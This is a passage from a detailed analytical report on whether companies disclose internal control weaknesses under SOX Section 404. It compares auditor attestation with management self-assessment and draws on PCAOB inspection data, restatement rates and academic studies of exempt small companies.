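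A Financial Executives Research Foundation report on 329 companies that had disclosed control deficiencies points the same way. According to Accounting Today's *Few Cos. Proactive in Control Deficiency Disclosures*, 54 percent of them made the disclosure because their outside auditor had identified the fault and told the audit committee. Only 28 percent had raised the fault with the auditor and the committee themselves. The foundation serves finance executives, so it had little reason to exaggerate the auditors' role. Its figures count companies, not faults, so they are not a direct check on Bedard and Graham's.

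### Weaknesses that appeared only at year-end

Researchers can also look for the auditor's contribution by comparing the annual report with what managers disclosed earlier in the same year. Nobody audits the officers' quarterly certifications, so if a material weakness first appears in the annual report, the auditor may have prompted the disclosure.

Hermanson and Ye (2009) studied 451 larger companies whose auditors gave adverse opinions in the first year of Section 404 reporting. *Occurrence and Consequences of Surprise Internal Control Disclosures* (Belina, 2018) reports that only 27 percent of them had warned investors of a material weakness in that year's quarterly reports. A later study found higher shares, 43 percent in 2007 and 41 percent in 2008.

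Belina's results suggest that auditors' control tests are not the main reason material weaknesses are disclosed at year-end without a quarterly warning. He extended the comparison to 2016 and included companies too small to need an attestation. At the larger companies, 78 percent of the material weaknesses disclosed at year-end came without a quarterly warning, compared with 77 percent at the smaller ones. If auditors' tests were the main cause, the share should have been much lower at the smaller companies, where no auditor was giving an opinion on the controls.

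More likely, managers and auditors both look harder at year-end. Managers carry out their full annual assessment then. Even exempt companies have their accounts audited, and the auditor may find errors that reveal a broken control. Some weaknesses will also have arisen after the last quarterly report. The surprises are therefore weak evidence about who found the weaknesses, though they are good evidence that quarterly certifications miss a lot.

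### Why "found first" is hard to measure

Bedard and Graham's figure has a different problem, because managers may repair faults before the auditor arrives. Suppose a company has 100 control faults in the spring. Its managers find 60 and repair 50 of them by autumn. The auditor then finds 26 of the 40 that managers missed. If the auditor's records list only the faults that are still open, they will include 36 faults, and the auditor will have found 26 of those, or 72 percent. But managers found 60 of the 86 faults discovered in total, or 70 percent.

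The example is invented, and real managers may have been much less diligent. But the same 72 percent could come from a company where managers found most of the faults or one where they found very few. A researcher would need to know how many faults managers had already repaired to tell the two apart.

Managers may also do fewer tests of their own because they expect the auditor to catch what they miss. The share of faults found by the auditor then overstates how many would go unnoticed without an audit, since managers who had to rely on themselves might search harder. But the prospect of an audit could also make managers search harder than they otherwise would. The faults they find then count as management's, although some of the credit belongs to the audit. It is not obvious which effect is larger.

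Records can credit the discovery of a fault to whichever side wrote it down, even when management and the auditor found it together. A clerk might tell the auditor during a walkthrough that nobody checks certain invoices, then mention the conversation to her manager, who adds the fault to management's list the same afternoon. Or the manager might have known about the fault for months and told the auditor, who then recorded it as a finding.

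The figure also predates the SEC's guidance for managers and the PCAOB's current standard for auditors. It seems safe to conclude that auditors found many faults that managers had not recorded, and that managers tended to rate faults as less severe than auditors did. But the exact share should carry little weight in estimates of what exempt companies miss today.

### Weaknesses that neither report disclosed

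Auditors miss weaknesses too, and a restatement sometimes exposes the failure. Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, summarized a study that the *Journal of Accounting Research* published the following year. It examined companies that had restated their accounts and had demonstrably had control weaknesses when the errors occurred. Only 32.4 percent of them had reported a material weakness in the internal control reports that accompanied the incorrect accounts. The others had told investors that their controls were effective, and the share reporting a weakness fell over time.

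This estimate is the share of companies with a real material weakness that report it. The share of all companies that report a weakness is a different figure, because it also depends on how many companies have one. The estimate appears to cover audited companies. Rice and Weber write that the companies "and their auditors" failed to report the weaknesses, and DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, describe the 68 percent that reported no weakness as companies with clean opinions from their auditors. The low rate therefore reflects the auditors' work as well as management's self-assessment.

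It is less clear how far the rate applies to other companies, and Rice and Weber are cautious about this themselves. If an auditor finds a broken control and makes the company correct the resulting error before publication, the company reports the weakness but has nothing to restate, so it never enters the sample. Restating companies are those whose errors nobody caught before publication, so their disclosure rate could be unusually low.

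A weakness that has not yet caused an error may be even less likely to be disclosed. Among companies that reported ineffective controls, 50 percent in the first year and 88 percent in the second had material or numerous adjustments to their accounts, made by the auditor or at year-end, according to Scarborough and Taylor in the *Journal of Accountancy* in 2007. SEC staff later expressed surprise that managers so rarely identified a material weakness when there was no material error.

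The share of restating companies that reported weaknesses beforehand also depends on which restatements are counted. Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu later studied 659 companies that announced restatements between November 2004 and the end of 2010. According to Global Compliance News' *Study Disclosing Internal Control Weaknesses May Backfire* (2015), 134 of them had reported material weaknesses beforehand, and another 314 acknowledged control problems only afterward. Those 134 were 20 percent of the whole sample but 30 percent of the companies that ever acknowledged a problem.

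DeFond and Lennox counted every company whose accounts later needed correcting, whether or not it admitted a weakness, and found much lower disclosure rates. Among clients of the Big Four, the largest accounting firms, whose accounts were materially wrong, auditors had given adverse control opinions to 19.9 percent in 2005, 3.8 percent in 2010 and 9.0 percent in 2013. DeFond and Lennox reason that a material error can occur only where there is a material weakness. This is a little too strict, since even good controls occasionally let an error through, so their figures probably understate the disclosure rate. Rice and Weber's figures may be too high, because a company that hid a weakness at first might also decline to admit it later, and would then drop out of the sample.

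Some missed weaknesses came to light quickly. *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* examined 56 companies where both management and the auditor overlooked material weaknesses in their initial reports and disclosed them only in amended ones.

### What inspectors found in the auditors' files

A restatement casts doubt on an auditor's opinion without showing what the auditor did wrong, but PCAOB inspectors can examine the audit work itself. In 2010 they began to focus on whether auditors had gathered enough evidence to support their opinions on controls. In December 2012 the PCAOB published a report on control audits by eight large accounting firms, including the Big Four. Goldmark (2013), in *Audit Watchdog Faults Accounting Firms*, described the problems as widespread and reported that nearly a quarter of the audits inspected in 2011 were deficient.

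The rate then rose. PCAOB board member Jeanette Franzel published the Big Four's results in a 2015 speech, *Current Issues, Trends, and Open Questions In Audits of Internal Control*. The table covers inspected audits that included an opinion on controls.

| Year of inspection | Big Four audits inspected | Audits with deficient work on controls | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 236 | 38 | 16% |
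| 2011 | 213 | 48 | 23% |
| 2012 | 197 | 64 | 32% |
| 2013 | 211 | 76 | 36% |

The audits in the last line were deficient, meaning that the auditor did not do enough to support its opinion. The opinion may still have been correct, so the figure does not show that more than a third of clean opinions were wrong. In the inspection reports that DeFond and Lennox studied, no inspector concluded that the auditor should have given an adverse opinion. The sample is also not representative, because inspectors choose audits partly because they look risky. The increase may be due more to closer inspection than to worse auditing.

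Some of the opinions were wrong, however. Franzel counted 33 cases among filings for 2013 in which an auditor replaced a clean opinion on controls with an adverse one, up from 22 for 2011. The 33 cases made up about 18 percent of all adverse opinions for 2013. Some of these replacements came during or after a PCAOB inspection. The count misses many older mistakes because auditors generally don't replace an opinion once they have issued the next year's.

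Auditors typically failed in testing controls. Across the inspections in DeFond and Lennox's study, inspectors found inadequate tests of controls in an average of 17 percent of audits, but an inadequate evaluation of a fault's severity in only 2 percent. In 2014, Franzel reported, auditors often failed to understand how transactions moved through the company and so chose the wrong controls to test. They also accepted managers' reviews without checking whether those reviews were precise enough to catch a material error. An auditor who accepted the pump manufacturer's comparison of monthly profit with the budget would have made this second mistake.

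Choosing the right controls to test seems especially important, because more testing of the wrong ones does not help much. In *Why do Auditors Fail to Report Material Weaknesses in Internal Controls?*, Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka used confidential PCAOB data on faults at audited companies and on deficiencies in the audits. They concluded that failing to identify the relevant controls was a significant and overlooked reason why auditors did not report weaknesses before restatements.

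### Whether inspections improved the audits

DeFond and Lennox tested whether auditors responded to the inspectors' criticism. Their article appeared in the *Journal of Accounting Research* in 2017, but the figures here come from the 2015 working paper. They collected 13,933 auditor opinions on controls for fiscal years 2010 to 2013, of which 409 were adverse. For each opinion, they looked up how often inspectors had criticized the audit firm's control audits in its most recent inspection report. They then tested whether more frequent criticism preceded more adverse opinions, allowing for differences between firms and years and for client characteristics such as size and losses.

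When the share of an audit firm's inspected audits with deficiencies in the work on internal control rose from 2.7 percent to 38.5 percent, the predicted chance of an adverse opinion rose from 2.0 percent to 5.2 percent. Criticism of other parts of a firm's audits had no such effect, which makes it less likely that firms became more careful after any bad report.

DeFond and Lennox offer several reasons to doubt that auditors protected themselves by giving more adverse opinions whether or not clients deserved them. After inspections that criticized auditors' work, adverse opinions became more common for clients whose accounts were wrong, and the increase was not greater for clients with no known errors. Audit fees also rose, which suggests that auditors did more work, although the rise was statistically significant only for the large firms that the PCAOB inspects every year. Firms that had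 given more adverse opinions did not receive better inspection results afterward, so auditors had little to gain by issuing them unnecessarily.

This is fairly good evidence, though not proof, that inspection makes auditors report more weaknesses. The PCAOB did not assign criticism to firms at random, and for a client that never restates, nobody can tell whether an adverse opinion was deserved. The improvement started from a very low level, and even in 2013, more than nine in ten Big Four clients with materially wrong accounts had clean opinions on their controls.

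Franzel reported that adverse opinions rose from 3.4 percent of all auditor opinions on controls in 2010 to 6.0 percent in 2014. But of the companies that announced restatements in 2014, over 76 percent received a clean opinion on their controls for that year, when the error was already known. Some may have fixed the control before year-end, in which case the clean opinion was right. Franzel thought others probably had weaknesses they had not disclosed.

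### An auditor whom the company pays

An obvious objection to relying on auditors is that the company being audited pays for the audit. An auditor that insists on reporting a material weakness embarrasses its client and may lose the next year's fee.

The evidence suggests that this pressure is real. Belina found that companies that disclosed material weaknesses were more likely to dismiss their auditors than companies with clean reports. Auditors may also lose business from other clients. Elizabeth Cowle and Stephen Rowe of the University of Arkansas found that auditors who report material weaknesses lose business and "are perceived as less attractive in the audit market", according to CFO Dive. Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to report an existing weakness if they paid their auditor larger fees for work other than auditing. This correlation is consistent with auditors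 protecting valuable clients, but companies that buy a lot of consulting may differ in other ways. Franzel had also heard that auditors find it difficult to persuade a client that it has a material weakness when there is no material error to show.

Defenders of the system reply that auditors have more to lose by staying silent, because the PCAOB inspects their work and they can face discipline or lawsuits. Some evidence supports the point about inspection. DeFond and Lennox cite interview research finding that bad inspection results hurt auditors' pay and chances of promotion, and they find that auditors give more adverse opinions after inspectors criticize them, despite the risk that clients will dismiss them. The pressure has to come from the regulator, because clients do not seem to apply it. Earlier research that they cite found that US accounting firms did not lose significant market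 share after unfavorable inspection reports. Companies seem to mind an auditor who reports their weaknesses more than one whose work inspectors have criticized.

The liability argument for disclosing weaknesses looks weaker. Rice, Weber and Wu looked for penalties on restating companies that had failed to report their weaknesses and found no sign that anyone was enforcing Section 404 against them. The American Accounting Association reported that penalties were more likely for companies that had reported weaknesses before restating. This held even among companies with signs of intentional misstatement. One possible reason is that a published weakness gives regulators and plaintiffs evidence that managers knew of it. The study concerns consequences for companies, so it is only indirect evidence of the risks to auditors. But an auditor cannot easily argue to a reluctant client that staying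 silent about a weakness is riskier than disclosing it.

The fact that clients pay their auditors also does not explain every failure. An auditor who tests the wrong controls may miss a weakness they would have been willing to report, and an auditor paid from public funds could make the same mistake. Inspection is useful partly because it can make auditors test more carefully and give them a reason to stand up to clients.

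How well it does so now is uncertain. Franzel reported some improvement in 2014 but said that inspection findings were still most common in control audits. More recent inspection results for the Big Four, which cover their audits of accounts as well as controls, are much better. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) examines whether the firms have improved or whether a deregulatory SEC has weakened the PCAOB, which inspects them. The PCAOB's internal processes are not public, so any answer is speculative, as the article acknowledges. The PCAOB has also proposed to rescind some of the quality-control rules for auditors that it adopted in 2024. According to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*, one of these rules would have required the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality-control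 systems.

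## Whether exempt companies disclose fewer weaknesses

In the raw figures, exempt companies report weaknesses far more often than companies whose controls are audited. According to Ideagen's *SOX 404 disclosures*, 37.3 percent of non-accelerated filers, all of them exempt, reported ineffective controls for fiscal 2025, compared with 3.8 percent of large accelerated filers, all of which need an attestation.

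### Reported weaknesses by company size

Accelerated filers, the middle group, disclose weaknesses at a rate much closer to that of the largest companies than to that of the smallest. The table combines averages from the SEC's 2020 rule on filer categories with later figures from Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* (2022). All the figures come from management reports.

| Filer category | Average, 2014–2018 | 2020 | 2021 |
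|---|---|---|---|
| Non-accelerated | 40.0% | 36.9% | 40.4% |
| Accelerated | 8.9% | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| Large accelerated | 4.1% | 3.8% | 5.3% |

Blank-check companies, or SPACs, distort the figures for some years. A SPAC is a listed shell that raises money to buy a private business. After the SEC issued guidance in April 2021, many SPACs had to correct their accounting for debt and warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price. Ideagen's *Financial restatements report* counts more than 1,000 SPAC restatements in 2021 and 13 in 2025. In most groups of SPACs, the share reporting ineffective controls rose above 70 percent. These disclosures are poor evidence of how well managers find weaknesses on their own, because the SEC had pointed out the same kind of error to all of them at once.

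Ideagen attributes about a third of the recent decline in adverse reports to the disappearance of SPACs. But SPACs cannot explain the gap between small and large companies, because the rate of adverse reports among non-accelerated filers was about 40 percent before the SPAC boom and is still 37.3 percent now that most SPACs have gone.

### Why the raw figures cannot settle the question

The share of companies that report a material weakness equals the share that have one multiplied by the disclosure rate, which is the share of those companies that report it. If half of all exempt companies have a weakness and 70 percent of those report it, then 35 percent of exempt companies report one. The result is also 35 percent if 87.5 percent have a weakness and only 40 percent of those report it. Investors see only the 35 percent, so they cannot tell these two cases apart.

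The audited companies' rate is just as ambiguous. If 12 percent of them have a weakness and three-quarters of those report it, the reported rate is 9 percent. Exempt companies could therefore report weaknesses almost four times as often as audited companies and still fail to report a much larger share of the weaknesses they have.

The raw figures at least set a lower limit on the disclosure rate. If every non-accelerated filer had a material weakness, the rate would be the 37.3 percent that reported one. If some have working controls, the rate must be higher, assuming that companies do not report weaknesses they do not have. So the rate for the whole group cannot be as low as the 32.4 percent that Rice and Weber found among restating companies. For large accelerated filers, the same reasoning gives a lower limit of 3.8 percent, which is too low to be useful.

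Exempt companies probably have more weaknesses. Ideagen reports that 83.6 percent of adverse management reports in 2025 mentioned too few accounting staff or too little training. A company with hardly any revenue may put off hiring a second accountant, as the SEC observed in its 2019 proposal to exempt more low-revenue companies. Its managers can see this weakness without testing anything, and they may admit it year after year.

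In 2018, 16.1 percent of non-accelerated filers had reported ineffective controls for four years in a row, compared with 1.0 percent of accelerated filers and 0.3 percent of large accelerated filers. Slow repairs raise the share of companies reporting weaknesses each year, even if new weaknesses arise equally often. For example, suppose that 10 new weaknesses arise each year in each of two groups of 100 companies, and that no company has two at once. If the first group repairs each weakness before the following year-end, 10 percent of its companies will report one every year. If weaknesses in the second group last for four year-ends, its rate will settle at 40 percent.

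The SEC also divided companies by revenue. The table gives average rates of ineffective controls for 2014 to 2017, with emerging growth companies in their own row.

| Type of company | Revenue below $100 million | Revenue of $100 million or more |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated filers (audited) | 7.5% | 9.2% |
| Non-accelerated filers (exempt) | 26.9% | 9.5% |
| Emerging growth companies (exempt) | 34.3% | 9.2% |

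All the exempt rates in this table are below the 40 percent average for non-accelerated filers, so the breakdown must omit many companies that report weaknesses more often. But among the companies it includes, the gap between exempt and audited companies appears only at low revenues, and the rates are almost equal at higher revenues.

But equal reported rates do not show that exempt companies disclosed the same share of their weaknesses. In those years, a non-accelerated filer with revenue above $100 million generally had a public float below $75 million, so the shares held by outside investors were worth less than one year's revenue. Some of these companies were probably in difficulty and had more control problems than companies with the same revenue and audited controls. If so, the same reported rate would mean that they disclosed a smaller share of their weaknesses. The SEC acknowledged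 that it could not easily separate how often weaknesses existed from how often companies detected and disclosed them.

### An estimate of the weaknesses left out

*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates how many exempt companies had weaknesses they did not report, and what those omissions cost. Its totals run from 2007, when small companies first had to publish management reports, to 2014.

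No auditor had given an opinion on these companies' controls, so Ge and colleagues had to infer which ones were likely to have a weakness. They counted a company as a suspected misreporter if its controls were probably ineffective but its managers had reported them as effective. Such inference is possible because weaknesses are more common in some companies than in others. According to the SEC, researchers have had some success predicting which companies' auditors will identify weaknesses that management did not. Useful signs include accumulated losses, past restatements, late filings and the extent of institutional ownership.

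Ge and colleagues studied 5,302 exempt firms, according to the law blog Free Writings. They estimated that 9.3 percent of those reporting effective controls actually had ineffective ones, compared with 5.8 percent with an auditor attestation. Attestation therefore reduces the estimated misreporting by a little more than a third.

They then compared three amounts:

- Exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees.
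- Suspected misreporters had $719 million less in operating performance, which Ge and colleagues attribute to weaknesses that nobody repaired.
- A $935 million fall in these companies' market value came later than it would have if they had disclosed their weaknesses.

Managers use the same records as investors, which helps explain the second amount. If a retailer's inventory records are wrong, it may reorder goods it already has and run out of others. The SEC cites a study in which companies that fixed weaknesses in how they tracked inventory later sold it faster and had higher sales and profits.

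The $935 million fall in value can't be added to the $719 million to give a total loss to the economy. When a company's share price stays too high for a year, people who buy during that year lose money when it falls, but the people who sold to them gain. Delayed disclosure also does some wider harm by leading investors to put capital in the wrong companies, but that harm need not be close to $935 million. Part of the fall in value may also reflect the lower earnings already counted in the $719 million.

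Even without the delayed fall in value, the estimated loss in performance is almost twice the saving in audit fees. But an attestation also takes up staff time, because employees have to help the auditor. For the somewhat larger companies it proposed to exempt in 2019, the SEC estimated annual savings of about $110,000 in audit fees and $100,000 in other costs. If that ratio also held for Ge and colleagues' sample, the total saving would be about $740 million, slightly more than the estimated loss in performance. The ratio might well be different for smaller companies, but the comparison is closer than it looks from audit fees alone.

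Shareholders of every exempt company benefit from lower audit fees, while shareholders of the few that misreport bear the losses. Investors cannot tell in advance which companies will misreport.

### How much depends on the prediction

All of the estimated costs depend on correctly identifying the companies with hidden weaknesses. This is hard because most companies that report effective controls probably do have effective controls, so even a prediction that is usually right can wrongly flag many companies.

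Ge and colleagues' estimate of 9.3 percent could be too high, because a prediction can wrongly flag companies whose controls work. Suppose 1,000 exempt companies report effective controls and 50 of them have a hidden weakness. A prediction correctly flags 30 of the 50 but also wrongly flags 60 of the other 950, an error rate of about 6 percent. It has flagged 9 percent of all the companies, although only 5 percent have a weakness, and two-thirds of those it flagged have effective controls. These numbers are invented, and Ge and colleagues' prediction may have been much more accurate.

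The estimate could also be too low. A prediction based on disclosed weaknesses will mostly identify companies that resemble the ones that disclosed them. If some kinds of weakness rarely appear in reports, perhaps because auditors miss them too, there are few examples to base the prediction on.

The difference between 9.3 and 5.8 percent is probably more reliable than either figure alone. If the prediction raises false alarms equally often with and without an attestation, they largely cancel out in the comparison. That assumption is questionable because exempt companies tend to be smaller and younger, and the prediction may flag a new company for its losses and late filing even if its few controls work well.

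The suspected misreporters' later results offer a partial check on the prediction. If Ge and colleagues had flagged companies at random, there would be no reason for the flagged companies' earnings and share prices to do worse than others'. The poor results suggest that these companies had real problems, but do not show that the problems were in their controls. A company that is losing customers may have past losses, late filings and falling earnings for reasons unrelated to its controls.

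The evidence for some underreporting is reasonably good, because only a very poor prediction would produce all of these results by accident. The dollar totals are less reliable, because they also depend on the weaknesses having caused the poor performance.

### Evidence that a management report may be enough

Kinney and Shepardson (2011), in *Do Control Effectiveness Disclosures Require SOX 404(b) Internal Control Audits?*, reached a more favorable view of self-assessment. Different parts of the law began to apply to small companies at different times between 2003 and 2008, and their study used these differences. Some companies had their first audit of controls from 2004. Exempt companies published their first management report a few years later, without an audit of controls.

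Many more small companies disclosed material weaknesses when they had their first control audit, but the increase was about as large among exempt companies when their managers first had to report on internal control. Audit fees more than doubled for the companies with a control audit and stayed high, while exempt companies' fees grew by about 10 percent a year. Kinney and Shepardson concluded that a management report combined with an ordinary audit of the accounts might be a cost-effective alternative to a control audit for small companies.

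This is plausible, because an exempt company's managers may also learn of weaknesses from the auditor of their accounts. Kinney and Shepardson also suggest that, even without a management report, companies could discover many weaknesses by asking what caused the accounting mistakes they already know about. That method would miss weaknesses that have not yet caused a mistake.

The comparison is much fairer than one between small companies and giants, but similar increases in reported weaknesses do not necessarily mean similar disclosure rates. Suppose 20 percent of the audited companies have a weakness, and a control audit raises the disclosure rate among those companies from 20 to 70 percent. The share of all audited companies reporting a weakness rises by 10 percentage points, from 4 to 14 percent. Now suppose 40 percent of the exempt companies have a weakness, and a management report raises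 the disclosure rate among them only from 20 to 45 percent. The share of all exempt companies reporting a weakness also rises by 10 points, from 8 to 18 percent, even though more than half of those with a weakness still do not disclose it.

The results also come from each group's first year. Managers may find many weaknesses the first time they assess their controls, and a control audit might matter more or less in later years. Kinney, Shepardson and Martin (2013) wrote in *Reflections on a Decade of SOX 404(b) Audit Production and Alternatives* that little was known about how well cheaper alternatives to control audits worked.

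In a later study, described on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Jenny McCallen and three co-authors compared companies with public floats between $25 million and $125 million from 2004 to 2015. A company with a float of $74 million should be much like one with $76 million, except that the second usually needs an attestation. Some companies below $75 million also needed one, because companies already in the accelerated category could then leave it only if their float fell below $50 million. The researchers therefore used the $75 million threshold to predict which companies would have an attestation.

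Exempt companies were slightly more likely to disclose a control weakness, and their disclosures seemed no less useful for predicting later restatements. McCallen and her co-authors take the higher rate as a sign that attestation leads companies to put more effort into their controls and so have fewer weaknesses to report. This may be right, but attestation could also lead companies to disclose a larger share of the weaknesses they have. The two effects would move the reported rate in opposite directions, so the lower rate among companies subject to attestation does not rule out the second.

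Companies just below the threshold may also differ from those just above it. The SEC describes studies in which companies near the line seemed to hold down their public float to avoid an attestation, for example by releasing bad news in the quarter when they measured the float. A company that expects an auditor to report weaknesses has more reason to do this. If enough such companies stayed below the line, the exempt group would have more weaknesses even before the exemption had any effect.

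A 2020 rule change provided another test by exempting many companies with revenue below $100 million, far fewer of which then had attestations. In its 2026 proposal to exempt more companies, the SEC cites a study that compared the exempted companies with those that still needed an attestation. It found no significant difference after the change in reported material weaknesses or financial reporting quality.

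That is better evidence than a comparison of companies that were always exempt with companies that were always audited, because auditors had recently examined the newly exempt companies' controls. But those recent audits are also a reason for caution, because controls that worked in 2019 will not all have failed by 2021, and the SEC expects the effects of an exemption to be gradual. If controls became slightly worse while managers became slightly less likely to report weaknesses, the number of reported weaknesses would also stay about the same.

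Companies that lose their exemption give some reason to think that auditors add disclosures. In fiscal 2021, 28.4 percent of first-time auditor attestations were adverse, compared with 5.8 percent of all attestations, according to Audit Analytics. The first-time rate has been at least 10 percent in almost every year since 2004. The SEC also notes research showing that companies that newly disclose weaknesses when they become subject to attestation tend to be younger and to have losses, low market values and few institutional investors.

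Some of the companies that disclosed a weakness in their first year of attestation may have reported the same one the year before, in which case the auditor revealed nothing new. Others were growing quickly and may have outgrown their controls. The first-time rate therefore overstates what attestation uncovers, though the auditor probably contributed to some of the new disclosures.

### Whether exempt companies misstate their accounts more often

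If exempt companies overlook more weaknesses, more errors should end up in their published accounts. One argument for the exemption is that exempt and audited companies restate their accounts at similar rates. The SEC's 2020 rule gives some support to this claim. The table shows what share of companies later restated their accounts for an average year between 2014 and 2017. As in the revenue table, emerging growth companies have their own row.

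| Type of company | Material restatements | All restatements |
|---|---|---|
| Non-accelerated filers (exempt) | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| Accelerated filers (audited) | 2.9% | 10.4% |
| Large accelerated filers (audited) | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| Emerging growth companies (exempt) | 3.9% | 12.8% |

Non-accelerated and accelerated filers restated for material errors at similar rates. Emerging growth companies, which are exempt, restated most often, and the largest audited companies restated least often. Emerging growth companies are also young, so the missing attestation may not be the reason for their high rate. In 2026 the SEC again found that emerging growth companies had the highest rate and that the rate for non-accelerated filers was only slightly higher than for accelerated filers.

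GAO's 2025 report gives a similar comparison, with rates of 2.5 percent for non-accelerated filers and 2.7 percent for accelerated filers. These figures come from the SEC's 2019 analysis of the years 2014 to 2016, so GAO's report does not independently confirm them. GAO's 2013 report found that the percentage of companies restating their accounts was generally higher among exempt companies than among others.

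More recent counts also look worse for exempt companies. Citing an Ideagen report, GAO says they made 77 percent of all restatements in 2021, although they were 49 percent of filers. SPACs accounted for 60 percent of the exempt companies' restatements. Without the SPACs' restatements, the exempt share would have been about 57 percent. The exempt companies' share of all restatements was 62 percent in 2023. These figures include restatements for immaterial errors, so they are not directly comparable with the SEC's rates for material ones.

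The two groups' equal rates in the SEC's table also partly reflect a difference in revenue. The non-accelerated group contains more low-revenue companies, which restate less often than others, perhaps because they have fewer sales to record wrongly. Among companies with revenue below $100 million, the SEC found that exempt non-accelerated filers were more likely to restate than audited accelerated filers.

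An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that among companies with low revenue, 1 percent of audited companies and 2 percent of exempt ones restate. Among companies with higher revenue, the rates are 3 percent for audited companies and 4 percent for exempt ones. If a quarter of the audited companies and three-quarters of the exempt ones have low revenue, both groups have an overall rate of 2.5 percent, even though exempt companies restate more often at each level of revenue.

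Exempt and audited companies differed in size even when both had low revenue. The low-revenue non-accelerated filers had median assets of about $20 million, compared with about $190 million for the audited companies that the SEC was proposing to exempt. Smaller companies tend to restate more often regardless of attestation, so size probably explains some of the difference. The SEC thought its comparison with exempt companies was more likely to give an upper bound on the effect of removing attestation than a direct estimate.

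A more basic limitation of restatements is that they happen only if someone finds the error. The restatement rate is roughly the share of companies with errors multiplied by the share of those errors that are found. If 6 percent of exempt companies have a material error and half of these are found, 3 percent restate. If 4 percent of audited companies have one and three-quarters are found, 3 percent also restate.

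Small companies attract less attention from analysts, journalists and large investors, so their errors could stay hidden longer. Consistent with this, the largest companies make relatively few material restatements but restate more often overall than non-accelerated filers, possibly because more people look for small errors in their accounts. Recent restatement rates are also incomplete, since a company may not discover an error from 2017 until several years later.

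Restatement announcements are also of limited use for judging how candid managers were beforehand. In a sample of 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023, GAO found that 73 percent of the exempt companies cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 59 percent of the others. The sample was small, and GAO warns against generalizing from it. The companies also already knew about their errors when they announced the restatements.

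Some researchers avoid the problem of undiscovered errors by studying accruals, which are amounts a company records before it pays or receives the cash, such as the expected cost of future repairs. Unusual accruals can indicate manipulation or poor estimates, even if the company never restates its accounts. *Was Dodd-Frank Justified in Exempting Small Firms from Section 404b Compliance?* uses measures of unusual accruals to compare changes in reporting quality at exempt and audited companies. Quality became significantly worse at exempt companies but not at audited ones, even when the audited group was limited to small companies.

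McCallen and her co-authors found no improvement in restatements or accruals from attestation among companies near the $75 million threshold. They also cite a 2019 study by Bhaskar, Schroeder and Shepardson, which found lower reporting quality among companies that had an attestation. According to the SEC, that study's result concerned companies with lower market values between 2007 and 2013, when control audits may have been worse than usual. Accruals are an indirect measure, since a change in a company's business can make them unusual. The studies of similar-sized companies therefore disagree, and the claim that exempt companies misstate their accounts no more often than other companies remains unproven.

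### How large the shortfall is

Ge and colleagues' percentages imply approximate disclosure rates. If 400 of 1,000 exempt companies report a weakness and 9.3 percent of the other 600 wrongly report effective controls, about 56 companies have a weakness they have not reported. Then 400 of the 456 companies with weaknesses disclose them, a rate of 88 percent. If attestation reduced misreporting to 5.8 percent of the companies that report effective controls, about 22 more companies would disclose, and the rate would be 93 percent.

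As the table shows, the result depends on how many companies report a weakness. The result also assumes that attestation changes only what companies disclose, not how well their controls work.

| Exempt companies reporting a weakness | Disclosure rate without attestation | Disclosure rate with attestation |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 88% | 93% |
| 20% | 73% | 84% |

On these assumptions, the exemption lowers the disclosure rate by about 5 to 11 percentage points. Both estimated rates are probably too high, because prediction cannot identify every weakness that managers and auditors miss. Rice and Weber found a much lower rate among restating companies. Although those companies are unusual, this is another reason to trust the estimated gap more than the rates themselves.

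The shortfall is probably largest among young companies with losses and little attention from outside investors, because these are the ones that tend to disclose new weaknesses when an auditor first tests their controls. For established companies near the $75 million threshold, there is little evidence of a shortfall, but a small one would be hard to detect. If 40 percent of these companies had a weakness and attestation raised the disclosure rate among those companies by 5 points, the share of all established companies near the threshold reporting a weakness would rise by only 2 points. A modest improvement in controls would offset that increase.

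Some exempt companies very likely report effective controls when an auditor would have found a material weakness. The number that do so is much less certain, because the best estimate comes from a single prediction that nobody can check directly. If exempt companies had a disclosure rate of 40 percent, as in the invented example, more than nine in ten non-accelerated filers would have to have a material weakness. That is possible, but these studies give little reason to believe it.

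## Why self-assessments leave weaknesses out

A management report can omit a material weakness because nobody at the company found it, because someone found it but rated it below material, or because managers knew it was material and didn't disclose it. Only the last necessarily involves dishonesty, but in all three cases investors read that controls were effective.

The losses multiply. Suppose that 100 companies each have one material weakness at year-end. Managers find 70 percent of the weaknesses, rate 70 percent of those they find as material, and report 80 percent of those they rate as material. The disclosure rate is then:

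70% × 70% × 80% = 39%

Of the 100 weaknesses, managers fail to find 30, rate 21 as less severe than they are, and withhold about 10. Even if managers disclosed every weakness they knew to be material, the disclosure rate would be only 49 percent.

These rates are invented, and the result is lower than the evidence on exempt companies suggests. One calculation from Ge and colleagues' estimates gave a disclosure rate of 88 percent, which would require a rate of about 96 percent at each step. The steps are also less separate in practice than in the calculation. A manager who would rather not disclose a weakness can avoid looking for it, or find it and decide it is minor.

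### Weaknesses that nobody finds

Having too few accountants can be a weakness in itself and can also keep other weaknesses hidden. At a small company, the people who could test the controls are often the same few who keep the accounts, and they can easily postpone testing in a busy month. Magnum Hunter Resources, a Texas oil company, grew quickly through acquisitions in 2010 and 2011. According to the SEC (2016), its accounting department could no longer finish the monthly accounts on time, and the staffing problems delayed a consultant's tests of its controls.

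Many managers do report the staffing problem, and Ideagen found that 76 percent of adverse management reports in 2025 were repeats. A company that admits every year to having too few accountants may well have other faults that its accountants have no time to find, but it has at least warned investors.

Light testing does more harm at a company that reports effective controls, but more testing does not always solve the problem. The bookkeeper at the hypothetical pump manufacturer could have doubled the sample from the incomplete list and still missed the nine late entries.

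Managers' test records stay in company files, so it is hard to say how common such mistakes are. PCAOB board member Jeanette Franzel reported in 2015 that SEC staff thought some of the inspectors' criticisms of auditors likely pointed to similar problems in managers' own evaluations. Among the restating companies that Rice and Weber studied, those whose auditors had put in more effort were more likely to have reported their weaknesses. This is consistent with some weaknesses going unreported because nobody looks hard enough, but auditors may also work harder where they already suspect trouble.

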